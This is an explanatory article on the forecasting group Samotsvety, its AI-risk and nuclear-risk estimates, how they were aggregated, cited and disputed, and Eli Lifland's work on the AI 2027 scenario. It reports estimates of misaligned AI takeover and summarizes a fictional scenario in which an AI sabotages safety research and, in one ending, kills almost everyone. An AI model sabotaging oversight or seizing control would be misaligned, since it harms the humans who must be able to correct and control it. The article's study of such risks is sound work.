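# Samotsvety Forecasting: the influence of its AI forecasts and the organizations its members joined or built

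## How Samotsvety formed and how it made its AI forecasts

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters who estimate the probabilities of political, technological and catastrophic events. It formed around a public prediction contest in 2020 and won that contest two years in a row. In September 2022 it published probabilities for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the harm it might do. The best known is a 25% chance that AI systems will take control from humanity by 2100. Much of the group's work addresses effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time and considers AI one of the gravest risks to humanity.

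Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland were the main founders of Samotsvety. Yagudin also runs the research firm Arb Research. Sempere worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) and then on Sentinel, which watches for emerging catastrophes. Lifland worked on the scenario AI 2027 at the AI Futures Project.

### Members and contest record

The founders began as a team on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting platform later renamed INFER and run by RAND. The questions were often narrow. WIRED's *Worried About Nuclear War?* (2022) gives as examples how many O-1 visas the United States would grant to Chinese nationals and the combined revenues of the largest technology firms.

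Over time the three invited others. Lifland wrote in Samotsvety's first post on AI risk that they looked for people with very strong accuracy records and sensible comments, mostly on the public site Good Judgment Open, with a few from INFER and Metaculus, another public site. Some members joined through social connections, which Lifland concedes made the group lean more towards effective altruism than it otherwise would have.

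Samotsvety's track-record page lists sixteen members, including a philosopher, a former public health doctor, a machine-learning doctoral student and someone who works in finance. Eight are superforecasters, meaning that the company Good Judgment has certified them as unusually accurate.

Forecasting sites commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, with 1 standing for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". Lower is better. Take a forecast of 80%:

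- The event happens: (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04
- The event does not happen: (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64

Some sites add the same gap for the opposite outcome, which doubles both figures. INFER ranked teams by a relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster's error with that of others on the same questions. A score of zero is about typical, and a more negative score is better.

On that scale the team scored -0.912 in 2020, against -0.062 for the runner-up, and -3.259 in 2021, against -0.889. An older version of the Samotsvety page gives the 2021 scores as -2.43 and -1.039, and neither version explains the change. The description of the team as "twice as good" as its nearest rival is probably based on the older scores, whose ratio is about 2.3, compared with about 3.7 for the current ones.

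Neither ratio reliably shows how much more accurate Samotsvety was. A score of zero means matching the accuracy of other forecasters, so a team can have several times its rival's relative score while making only somewhat smaller errors. The scores must also be totals over many questions, because the Brier gap on a single question cannot exceed 2, so they depend on how many questions a team answered as well as how accurately it answered them. The ranking is more reliable, because Samotsvety came first in both years on either version of the page.

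Members' individual records provide some independent evidence of their forecasting skill. On Good Judgment Open, Yagudin's Brier score was 0.185 where the median was 0.275, and the twelve members with listed scores all had errors between 18% and 37% below the median. This is partly because the group invited people who already had good scores. Members also bet their own money. In late February 2022 they staked around $14,000 on a Russian invasion of Ukraine before the end of the year and, WIRED reported, won just over $32,000.

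### The nuclear-risk forecast of March 2022

The invasion led to the group's first widely read forecast. Some people in London were wondering whether to leave the city, and Samotsvety (2022) tried to answer them with a number. Between 6 and 10 March eight forecasters, five of them members at the time, estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London over the following month. They broke the question into steps, and their combined answers ran as follows:

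- Russia and NATO exchange nuclear weapons within the month: 0.067%
- London is hit, given such an exchange: 18%
- An informed person fails to get out beforehand: 25%
- Someone still in London dies: 78%

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 24-in-a-million chance of death, or 24 micromorts. For a person with fifty years left to live, that is an expected loss of around ten hours, and the group did not recommend evacuating.

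To combine its members' forecasts, the group dropped the highest and lowest, converted the remaining probabilities to odds, took the geometric mean of those odds, and converted the result back to a probability. Dropping the two extremes made a large difference. With all eight forecasters included, the figure fell to 3.1 micromorts, because the lowest forecast was 0.0001 and a value that close to zero greatly lowers a geometric mean.

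The group also commissioned a check from Clay Graubard, a forecaster who had been following the war more closely. His rough figures implied a 1.3% yearly chance of nuclear war between Russia and NATO, not far from the group's 0.8%. Other reviewers estimated a higher risk. Jacob Hilton, whose earlier analysis the group had drawn on, had arrived at a figure about ten times the group's. Scoblic (2022), in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*, called the reasoning questionable and also gave an estimate about ten times larger. The group attributed most of that gap to an assumption that well-informed readers would not leave London in time, which accounted for a factor of three, and to a poor method of averaging older estimates, which accounted for another factor of 1.5 to 3.

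A month in which nothing happened to London could not show whether 24 or 240 micromorts was the better estimate, because that outcome was overwhelmingly likely under both. The forecast therefore has to be judged by its reasoning and by the forecasters' record on other questions. The same is true of the group's later AI forecasts, which cover much longer periods.

Sempere and Yagudin (2022) returned to the subject in *Samotsvety nuclear risk update October 2022*, giving a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. They put the chance of a strike on London at 0.02% if each step of the escalation took no more than a month, and at 0.36% if each could take up to a year. A day after publication, Samotsvety (2022) changed its estimates because of an aggregation error and noted that, with so few forecasters, the results were fairly sensitive to each one's forecast.

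### The AI forecasts of September 2022

Lifland organized the AI forecasts in response to two requests. In a review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*, he wrote that he had expected the group to be very sceptical of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, but almost all the forecasters gave at least a 5% chance of AI disempowering humanity by 2070. A reader, Peter Wildeford, asked for the group's actual numbers. Separately, the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, asked for forecasts on three questions of its own. Lifland surveyed the members on five questions, including the foundation's three, and eleven members took part.

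| Question | Condition | All 11 | The 5 not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | No earlier catastrophe prevents APS-AI | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | No earlier catastrophe prevents it | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | None | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
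| AGI by 2100 | None | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. APS-AI is Carlsmith's label for systems that are advanced, able to plan, and strategically aware. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches capable humans across most tasks. The FTX Foundation instead defined AGI by its effects, as AI that changes the world about as much as cheap systems that could replace all human labour would.

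The 25% and the 38% therefore measure different things. The 25% covers only takeover by AI with goals its makers did not intend, and it allows for the possibility that sufficiently advanced AI never arrives this century. The 38% assumes AGI by 2070 and covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, whether or not the AI seizes control. Dividing 25% by the 81% for transformative AI gives roughly 31% for takeover if such AI does arrive, which accounts for about half of the gap between the two estimates.

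Lifland calculated the separate column for five forecasters to reduce worries about in-group bias. Most of the five had barely engaged with effective altruism before they joined. Their estimates are slightly higher than the full group's for the arrival of advanced AI by 2100 but much lower for the danger it poses, so the disagreement is mainly about what AI would do. The column is weak evidence. If Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts here too, as he did for the full group, each figure rests on three people.

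Most of the forecasters had read Carlsmith's report, though those short of time may have skimmed it or watched a presentation. They discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. Lifland had done research on making models robust to adversarial inputs and had worked at Ought, which applied AI to open-ended reasoning. He did not publish the forecasters' reasons because they did not have time to write them up.

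Hickman, a member of the group, recalls in *How Not To Predict The Future* that they tried several ways of breaking the question down. Two that she found plausible gave her answers that differed by a factor of more than nine. Carlsmith's version multiplies the probabilities of six steps, from whether powerful AI will be feasible to whether the loss of human control would amount to an existential catastrophe. Hickman's probabilities were 80%, 95%, 80%, 60%, 55% and 80%, which come to 16.1%. Another member, Jonathan Mann, proposed a breakdown into motive, means and opportunity, plus the chance that all of these come together in one place. That version gave her 1.7%. She advises averaging several models, giving more weight to those that make more sense, and then relying on intuition.

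The forecasters' estimates of the probability of AI takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so the headline figure is better read as a midpoint among people who disagreed deeply than as a shared belief. In the comments under Samotsvety's post on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, Lifland asked readers not to overestimate the precision of the estimates and to treat them as "a few data points among many".

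### The January 2023 update

Four months later Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked Samotsvety for a new estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, to use in a literature review. Members met on 21 January 2023, and Samotsvety published eight individual forecasts alongside the averages. Epoch later reworked the numbers for the review.

This time AGI meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try in good faith to identify the machine and the human participants try to prove they are human. The human standard was a person in the top 5% for general and specific knowledge, with access to experts on various topics. To pass, the AI had to seem more human than at least a third of the human participants to at least half of the judges. The group knew this definition was imperfect, since judges might still spot an AI long after it became enormously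 capable, and told forecasters to follow its spirit.

The forecasters' mean probability of AGI was 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Each forecaster also named the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and those years averaged 2041. Two answers, 2050 and 2060, raise that average, while the other six fall between 2034 and 2039.

The eight forecasts for 2030 show how the aggregation works. They were 0.39, 0.28, 0.26, 0.35, 0.40, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.23.

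1. Divide each probability by one minus itself to get odds. For 0.39 that is 0.39 / 0.61 = 0.639. The full list is 0.639, 0.389, 0.351, 0.538, 0.667, 0.493, 0.250 and 0.299.
2. Multiply the eight odds together, which gives about 0.00115, and take the eighth root, which is 0.429.
3. Turn that back into a probability: 0.429 / 1.429 = 30.0%.

Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts, 0.40 and 0.20, as Lifland had done in 2022, leaves six forecasts whose odds have a geometric mean of 0.437, equivalent to a probability of 30.4%. The ordinary average of all eight forecasts is 30.5%. The choice of method hardly matters when forecasters agree this closely, but it can matter a good deal when they don't. For example, forecasts of 3% and 91.5%, the extremes on the takeover question, have an ordinary average of 47%, while the geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to 37%.

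The group described its earlier forecasts as "a bit lower" than the new ones. That is fair for 2100, where the forecast rose from 73% to 81%, but it understates the nearer-term change, from 32% by late 2042 to close to even odds by 2041. Some of the increase may come from the new definition, which requires a convincing imitation of a knowledgeable human rather than a transformed economy.

Samotsvety gave its own reasons for the change. Members had had more time to consider the arguments and how much to worry that they were hearing a biased selection of them. Some still gave substantial weight to sceptical estimates from general rules such as Laplace's law, which puts the chance of a first occurrence next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without one. But the group as a whole had moved towards picturing AI progress year by year and asking what might slow it, such as a war over Taiwan. Members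 had also spent a lot of time using the latest AI systems, watched others build applications on them, and seen Microsoft in talks to invest more in OpenAI.

The update included two caveats. The group's track record comes mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolve within twelve months, and members who find AI important may have been the most likely to take part. The first caveat is more serious because winning on INFER is good evidence of skill at weighing news and base rates over a year, but only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting as far ahead as 2050.

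### Who asked for forecasts, and who paid

The group's earliest known client was Upstart, an AI lending platform interested in forecasting methods. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) wrote a report for Upstart that October and later published it as *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*. The introduction names Upstart but doesn't mention a fee. According to the posts on the two AI exercises, the FTX Foundation and Epoch asked for those forecasts. The posts don't mention payment from either.

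There is firmer evidence of funding for the March 2022 nuclear forecast, though the money came after the work was done. In the discussion under the Samotsvety (2022) post, a commenter said they had recommended retroactive funding through the regranting program of the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, which let selected people recommend grants. The commenter thought the forecast was valuable and believed that nobody else had funded it. They also believed that the Centre for Effective Altruism had agreed to pay for possible updates. The commenter gave no amount.

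The FTX Foundation's three AI questions closely resemble those in a competition that the Future Fund opened on 23 September 2022, two weeks after Samotsvety's answers appeared. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's mind about AI. Its questions also covered AGI by 2043, AGI by 2100, and catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, and its definition of AGI contains the wording that Lifland had quoted. Nick Beckstead's own starting probabilities were 20%, 60% and 15%, all lower than Samotsvety's 32%, 73% and 38%, although his catastrophe question covered only loss of control over AI.

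Given the overlap, the foundation may have wanted the forecasts while it was preparing the prize, but the announcement does not name Samotsvety and Lifland's post does not mention a prize. The rules also admitted only work published after the announcement. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Samotsvety has published little under its own name since the 2023 update. As of May 2026, the latest post in its blog feed was from October 2024. In that post, seven members estimated the chances that various catastrophes would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. It ended with thoughts on what the estimates meant for Sentinel.

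## How the forecasts were cited and disputed in debates about AI risk

When Samotsvety's first AI forecasts appeared on the EA Forum in September 2022, one reader praised them but doubted that anyone could cite a forum post to people who look for signs of prestige. Lifland replied that he disliked academic credentialism but offered to help anyone who wanted to write the post up as a formal report. Epoch partly did so four months later, in a literature review that listed the group's numbers beside better-known estimates. By 2026, the numbers had also appeared, in a somewhat different form, in a report from RAND, the American policy research organization.

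### From Epoch's review to RAND's report

Epoch AI compared ten forecasts of AGI or transformative AI, five based on explicit models and five on judgment. The judgment-based forecasts came from Samotsvety, Metaculus users, a survey of 738 machine-learning researchers, and the personal estimates of Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, both then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Eight Epoch staff members divided weight among these five according to how likely they thought each forecaster was to be well calibrated on the problem, meaning that events given a 30% chance would happen about 30% of the time. Samotsvety received an average weight of 0.40, compared with 0.23 for Metaculus and 0.08 for the researchers' survey.

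Five of the eight gave Samotsvety their largest weight, and the individual weights ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. Epoch attributes the result to the staff's familiarity with the group and their trust in its forecasting ability. The 0.40 measures Samotsvety's reputation among eight people, who had no resolved AGI forecasts to judge by. The high weight made little difference to Epoch's combined forecast, because the other four forecasts combined were close to Samotsvety's. Leaving the group out and scaling up the remaining weights lowers the combined probability of AGI by 2050 from 57% to about 55%.

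Epoch fitted a smooth curve to each of the eight members' forecasts and then combined the curves, instead of using the group's published averages.

| | Samotsvety's own average | Epoch's refitted figure |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 31% | 28% |
| AGI by 2050 | 63% | 60% |
| AGI by 2100 | 81% | 89% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2026 | 2024 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2041 | 2043 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2164 | 2104 |

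The differences are small around the middle and large at the far end. Two of the eight forecasters had put the chance of AGI ever arriving at 80% to 90%, because some other catastrophe might come first. Epoch's usual curve, a gamma distribution, eventually approaches 100%, so it cannot represent that view. That limitation probably explains much of the rise in the 2100 figure, since Samotsvety got 82% by applying the same averaging method to the raw answers. The refit also gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, although no member had named a year before 2025. Epoch warned that its fitted curves would miss some of what forecasters believed.

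In an appendix to their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give 28% and 2043 as the team's aggregate but leave out the warning. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The appendix describes the forecast as one about "AGI or transformative AI", although Samotsvety had forecast an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test. It says that the team trims extreme forecasts, as Lifland did in 2022, but the 2023 averages include all eight. It also says that Epoch rated the forecast as the most methodologically credible of its kind, but Epoch's staff had been asked about calibration and had mostly relied on their trust in the forecasters.

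A reader of the appendix would conclude that a respected team expected AGI or transformative AI around 2043. The team had forecast something narrower, with an average median two years earlier. The two-year difference hardly matters for most purposes, but the change of definition does, because an AI could imitate a knowledgeable human well before or well after it transformed the economy.

A CNN article distorted the group's nuclear forecasts more badly. It put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon against London before February 2023 at 0.8%. Samotsvety's *Media mentions* page quotes the article, and a footnote explains that 0.8% was a yearly probability of a deadly nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. The group had put the chance of London being hit if such an exchange happened at 18%, so CNN's figure was more than five times too high.

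### What the endorsements were for

Praise for Samotsvety has mostly concerned its contest record. Jason Matheny, who heads RAND and earlier funded forecasting research for the US intelligence agencies, told Vox that he admired the group's accuracy and its commitment to scoring itself, which he called "really rare institutionally". RAND operates INFER, so Matheny was praising the most successful users of its platform. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, repeated the claim that the team was about twice as good as its nearest rival. If tournaments exist to show whom to trust, he wrote, "the answer is 'these guys'". Karnofsky only listed Samotsvety among several forecasting organizations that intrigued him.

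None of the passages that Samotsvety quotes on its media page gives the group's probability for AGI or AI takeover. The later passages use the group's reputation to introduce a person. *The New York Times* said Lifland had a record of accurately forecasting world events, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called Samotsvety "the world's top forecasting team" while introducing the people behind the scenario AI 2027. A reputation earned on questions about visas and company revenues thus lent credibility to very different forecasts.

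### The clash with the XPT

Alexander's reasoning also supports some people who disagreed with Samotsvety. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants made their own forecasts, debated them in teams and wrote their reasons. Hickman, a member of Samotsvety, helped analyse the data.

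Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the institute. The table combines the timelines from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* with the risk figures from a companion post, both by Hadshar. The XPT figures are medians.

| Subject | Samotsvety | XPT superforecasters | XPT AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from AI by 2100 | 25% (takeover) | 2.13% (over a tenth of humanity dies within five years); 0.38% (extinction) | 12%; 3% |
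| Harm if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% (existential catastrophe, no deadline) | 1% (extinction by 2100); 3% (by 2200) | 6%; 7% |
| AGI, defined by its effects | 32% by late 2042; 73% by 2100 | 13% by 2070 | 20% by 2070 |
| Median date for AI that passes an adversarial Turing test | 2041 | 2060 (with three further tests) | 2046 (with three further tests) |

The second row has the widest gap, 38% against 1%, and much of it may come from how the questions were worded. The XPT's main question counted extinction as a population below 5,000, and its follow-up survey asked about "human extinction". Samotsvety's question covered any existential catastrophe, which would include a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of AI. Samotsvety's question also had no deadline, and moving the superforecasters' deadline from 2100 to 2200 triples their answer. One difference narrows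 the gap, because the survey asked for the chance of extinction after AGI arrives without requiring that AI cause it.

The superforecasters' other answers allow a rough correction. They thought AI was 5.6 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction. Applying that ratio to their 3% estimate for extinction by 2200 gives about 17%. That is probably too high, since a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity need not be existential, although it also leaves out takeovers that kill few people. Samotsvety's figure is still more than twice as high.

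Differences in definition explain less of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. The survey defined AGI almost word for word as the FTX Foundation did, yet the superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070, while Samotsvety gave it 32% by about 2042. But the superforecasters' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In the tournament itself, they gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, close to Samotsvety's 73% for AGI by that year. They also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The 2100 figure should be at least as high, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. The AI experts made the same mistake by a wider margin, giving 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

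Selection can explain some of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates. Samotsvety recruited partly through effective altruism, but the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining still estimated the risk at 23%, compared with the superforecasters' 1%. Half of Samotsvety's listed members are themselves superforecasters, so forecasting credentials do not distinguish the two groups.

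It is unclear which group spent more time on the question. Samotsvety's members discussed Carlsmith's report in a few weekly meetings. XPT participants had months, but they divided that time among pandemics, nuclear war and many other subjects. Carlsmith also argues in the report that the danger is serious, so studying it closely may have raised Samotsvety's estimates as well as informed them.

There is little evidence about which group to believe. The XPT rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters may have done well because they form a small social group and know each other's views. But Sarma and colleagues describe a test by Jacob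 Steinhardt in which superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by wider margins than other forecasters did, and were still underestimating it two years in. That is a reason to doubt their long timelines, but it is weak evidence about whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

Lifland argued from experience that Samotsvety was better than superforecasters in general. He, Sempere and Yagudin had taken three of the top four places on INFER, ahead of every superforecaster there. A few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters had put the chance of no invasion at 84%, while he had put it at 55%. Another forecaster objected that anyone can find a few bad predictions by an elite group after the fact, and that a fair comparison needs questions chosen in advance. Lifland agreed and said he would welcome such a contest.

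### Metaculus and the other objections

A reader of the September 2022 post asked why Metaculus users put the risk at about 2% when Samotsvety put it at 25%. The gap again comes partly from definitions, because the Metaculus question concerned AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. Lifland replied that Metaculus rewards shallow forecasts on many questions and lets anyone take part. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Another commenter pointed out that forecasters who wrongly predict survival would not lose points, because they would be dead.

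Lifland's criticism is reasonable, but it also weakens some evidence in Samotsvety's favour. In Epoch AI's table, Metaculus users gave AGI a 29% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 83% by 2100, almost exactly Samotsvety's figures. If Metaculus users' forecasts are too shallow to count against Samotsvety on risk, their agreement on timelines should not count for much either.

The group concedes that its record covers mostly geopolitical and technology questions that resolve within a year. Its defenders can say that few other people who forecast AGI have any measured record. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether forecasting skill or knowledge of AI matters more here. They recommend tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because the results could show whose longer-term forecasts deserve more weight. In a 2024 forum debate about funding for forecasting, one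 critic cited Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, as saying that vague long-term questions are hard because they give no feedback. Nathan Young, who works in forecasting, replied that "You can get feedback from 5 years in 5 years." That applies to Samotsvety's 31% forecast for AGI by 2030, but not to a forecast of AI takeover by 2100.

Lifland's separate column for five members does not fully remove the influence of effective altruism, because several of the five had become more involved in the movement since joining Samotsvety. Their 14% forecast for takeover may also reflect discussions with more worried colleagues. That forecast is still several times the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe, so recruitment from the movement alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters.

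One worry about the 2023 update was that the members who chose to take part were those interested in AI. Samotsvety answered that nearly the same people had taken part the previous time. This makes it less likely that a change of participants caused the increase between the two exercises, but it doesn't show that either set of forecasters was representative of the group.

A more damaging objection is that Samotsvety published its 2022 forecasts without reasons, so readers could not check why one member gave 3% and another 91.5%. Lifland said large differences on such questions often come from deep disagreements in intuition, and that a narrow range would have made him worry about members copying each other. He had published his own reasoning elsewhere, estimating a 35% chance of takeover, and thought further reflection could move his estimate anywhere between 10% and 90%.

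The XPT's reasoning is better documented, because Hadshar summarizes the arguments its teams made. Sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including millions in remote places, and expected people to defend themselves. Those more worried pointed to biological and nuclear weapons and to the possibility that AI would need to succeed only once. Several of the sceptics' arguments concern extinction specifically and would be weaker reasons to doubt a takeover that left most people alive. Without a comparable summary from Samotsvety, readers cannot tell how far the two groups disagreed about the same thing.

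### Doubts from inside the group

Lifland never presented the forecasts as the best available. In the 2022 post he ranked the sources he would defer to on existential risk from AI:

1. Individuals with very good judgment who have spent a great deal of time forecasting the risk, such as Cotra and Carlsmith
2. Samotsvety's combined forecasts
3. A combined forecast from superforecasters
4. AI experts with very good judgment who have spent less time on the question

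He admitted to bias in ranking Samotsvety above superforecasters, and was least sure where to place the AI experts, who he thought might belong as high as second. He gave little weight to general surveys of AI researchers because their answers changed a lot with the wording. The ranking does not clearly support the 25%. Carlsmith put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in his report, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

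By 2024 Lifland was more openly doubtful about forecasting as a source of authority. When Open Philanthropy announced that February that forecasting was now an official area for grants (Tereick 2024, *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*), Lifland posted a long comment as elifland. He wrote that effective altruists often overrate superforecasters and that "they're not magic". He guessed that 30% to 60% of people working full time on AI safety could become superforecasters if they put in the time.

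Lifland mainly argued that the value of general forecasting skill depends on how specialized and complex a question is. He noted that anyone wanting the best move in a chess game would ask a grandmaster rather than a superforecaster, while superforecasters are selected for doing well on short-term, often geopolitical questions. He found it very unclear where long-term AI forecasts fall between those extremes. He also recalled that superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's estimate had not been very useful. He wanted more forecasts of AI risk from people with relevant expertise, a better forecasting record than most superforecasters, or ideally both.

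He mainly criticized forecasts in which many people spend a little time on a question and have little reason to explain themselves. Samotsvety's members had spent weeks on Carlsmith's report, but they too had little reason to explain themselves in the 2022 exercise.

Sempere contributed to the January 2023 timelines update and in the same month published an essay sceptical of arguments for existential risk from AI. A person can consistently expect AGI fairly soon and doubt the arguments that it will be catastrophic.

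### Did the forecasts change any decisions?

The FTX Foundation asked for some of the 2022 forecasts. Its Future Fund may have considered them but did not adopt them, since the starting probabilities for its AI prize were all well below Samotsvety's.

In the comments on Tereick's announcement, Habryka guessed that forecasting work on AI timelines had shifted more charitable money in recent years than any other research intervention. That work includes Cotra's model and much else, and he did not single out Samotsvety or name a grant that its forecasts had changed. The announcement lists Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute among Open Philanthropy's earlier forecasting grantees. Both had produced far lower estimates of AI risk than Samotsvety.

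The XPT suggests that even large disagreements about probability may have limited effects on spending. Hadshar reports that participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of each, although the superforecasters thought AI less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe this century. A funder who believed the superforecasters and one who believed Samotsvety could both have decided to spend more on AI safety.

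Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because they cannot tell from a probability alone what their own choices would change. They recommend conditional questions, such as how a forecast would shift under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. Three of Samotsvety's five AI questions in 2022 were conditional, either on AGI arriving by 2070 or on no earlier catastrophe preventing advanced AI. None of the five covered how much a particular grant, law or safety measure would reduce the risk.

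## Eli Lifland, the AI Futures Project and AI 2027

Samotsvety published its 2022 AI forecasts with almost no reasoning, but Lifland has explained his reasoning at length in later work, some of which events have already tested. He is a research lead at the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, and co-wrote its best-known work, *AI 2027*, with four others. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from unreliable assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

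AI 2027 is not a Samotsvety forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI, directs the project. Lifland is the only one of the five authors who helped found Samotsvety.

### Who wrote the scenario

In episode 50 of AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, Lifland described who did what on AI 2027. He wrote the first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo, and Thomas Larsen joined about six months later. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative, but all three worked on every part. Near the end, Lifland concentrated on the supporting forecasts of timelines and takeoff (the period between the automation of coding and superintelligence). Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had vouched for Samotsvety, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

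The AI 2027 website listed Lifland as first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs the platform where Samotsvety became known. The AI Futures Project's site now lists him as second. Both biographies cite his individual ranking but do not mention Samotsvety.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its coding in early 2027, and China steals its most advanced model. AI systems then improve their successors faster and faster. When staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain races on, and by 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone. In the other, it slows down for a few months and, with a lot of luck, keeps control. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to write a more robust good ending but couldn't make the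 geopolitics realistic.

The title *AI 2027* gives the year its authors considered most likely for these events, but their medians were later. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still put more than half the probability on later years. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was about 2031. Many readers took the title as a prediction that everything in the scenario would happen in 2027. At the launch, Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The authors added a note about the medians to the scenario's website in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

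Lifland's median was still about ten years earlier than the 2041 average from Samotsvety's January 2023 exercise, though the definitions of AGI differ.

### How the forecast worked

The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing in 2024, not the output of a model. He thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. The timelines and takeoff models came later. Lifland told AXRP that they were mainly a way to explain the team's reasoning, since moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

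The timelines model relies on a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The forecast then has four steps:

1. Extend the trend in time horizons. Lifland put 45% weight on exponential growth, 45% on faster growth and 10% on slower growth.
2. Decide what time horizon would make an AI a superhuman coder. An AI company would be indifferent between having this AI and having 30 copies of each of its human coders, all working 30 times faster.
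3. Adjust for the help that AI gives to AI research, which brings the date forward.
4. Estimate the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence, by way of an AI that beats the best humans at research as well as coding.

For the last step, the authors estimated how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided by how much the AI would speed them up. Lifland gave the example of three years of human work done five times as fast, which takes 0.6 years. The speed-up estimates drew on surveys, but the estimates of "human-only years" were rougher, and Lifland called them probably the biggest weakness of the method. This part of the model assumed that the company got no additional chips.

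The faster-than-exponential curve matters most for the timing. Lifland's main argument for it is that an AI better than humans at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. He also thinks going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks.

In the 2025 model each doubling of the time horizon took 90% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.4 months, then 4.86, and the whole infinite series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite within five years, however short it was at the start. Small changes to the 90% move that date a long way:

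- Each doubling takes 80% as long: 30 months
- Each doubling takes 90% as long: 60 months
- Each doubling takes 95% as long: 120 months

Lifland said the original figure was crude and that it just "seems roughly reasonable". Filan suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well and get 2045. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters agree on a trend to extrapolate.

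### What critics found and what the authors changed

The pseudonymous blogger titotal published the best-known technical critique in 2025. Lifland told AXRP that titotal made some good points about the timelines model and that the team adjusted it in response. He rejected some of the other specific criticisms and disagreed with nearly all of titotal's arguments against the value of making such forecasts. He also credited Peter Johnson, who had found problems in the model earlier but did not write a long post about them.

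One error made the model's forecast of software progress too fast. In the model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast from then on. But researchers use up the easier improvements first, so the same effort produces less later. The team had also published a graph of the time-horizon forecast with the wrong curve. By early 2026, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a correct central trajectory for a 2027 arrival, but 0.66 times the pace of the published curve.

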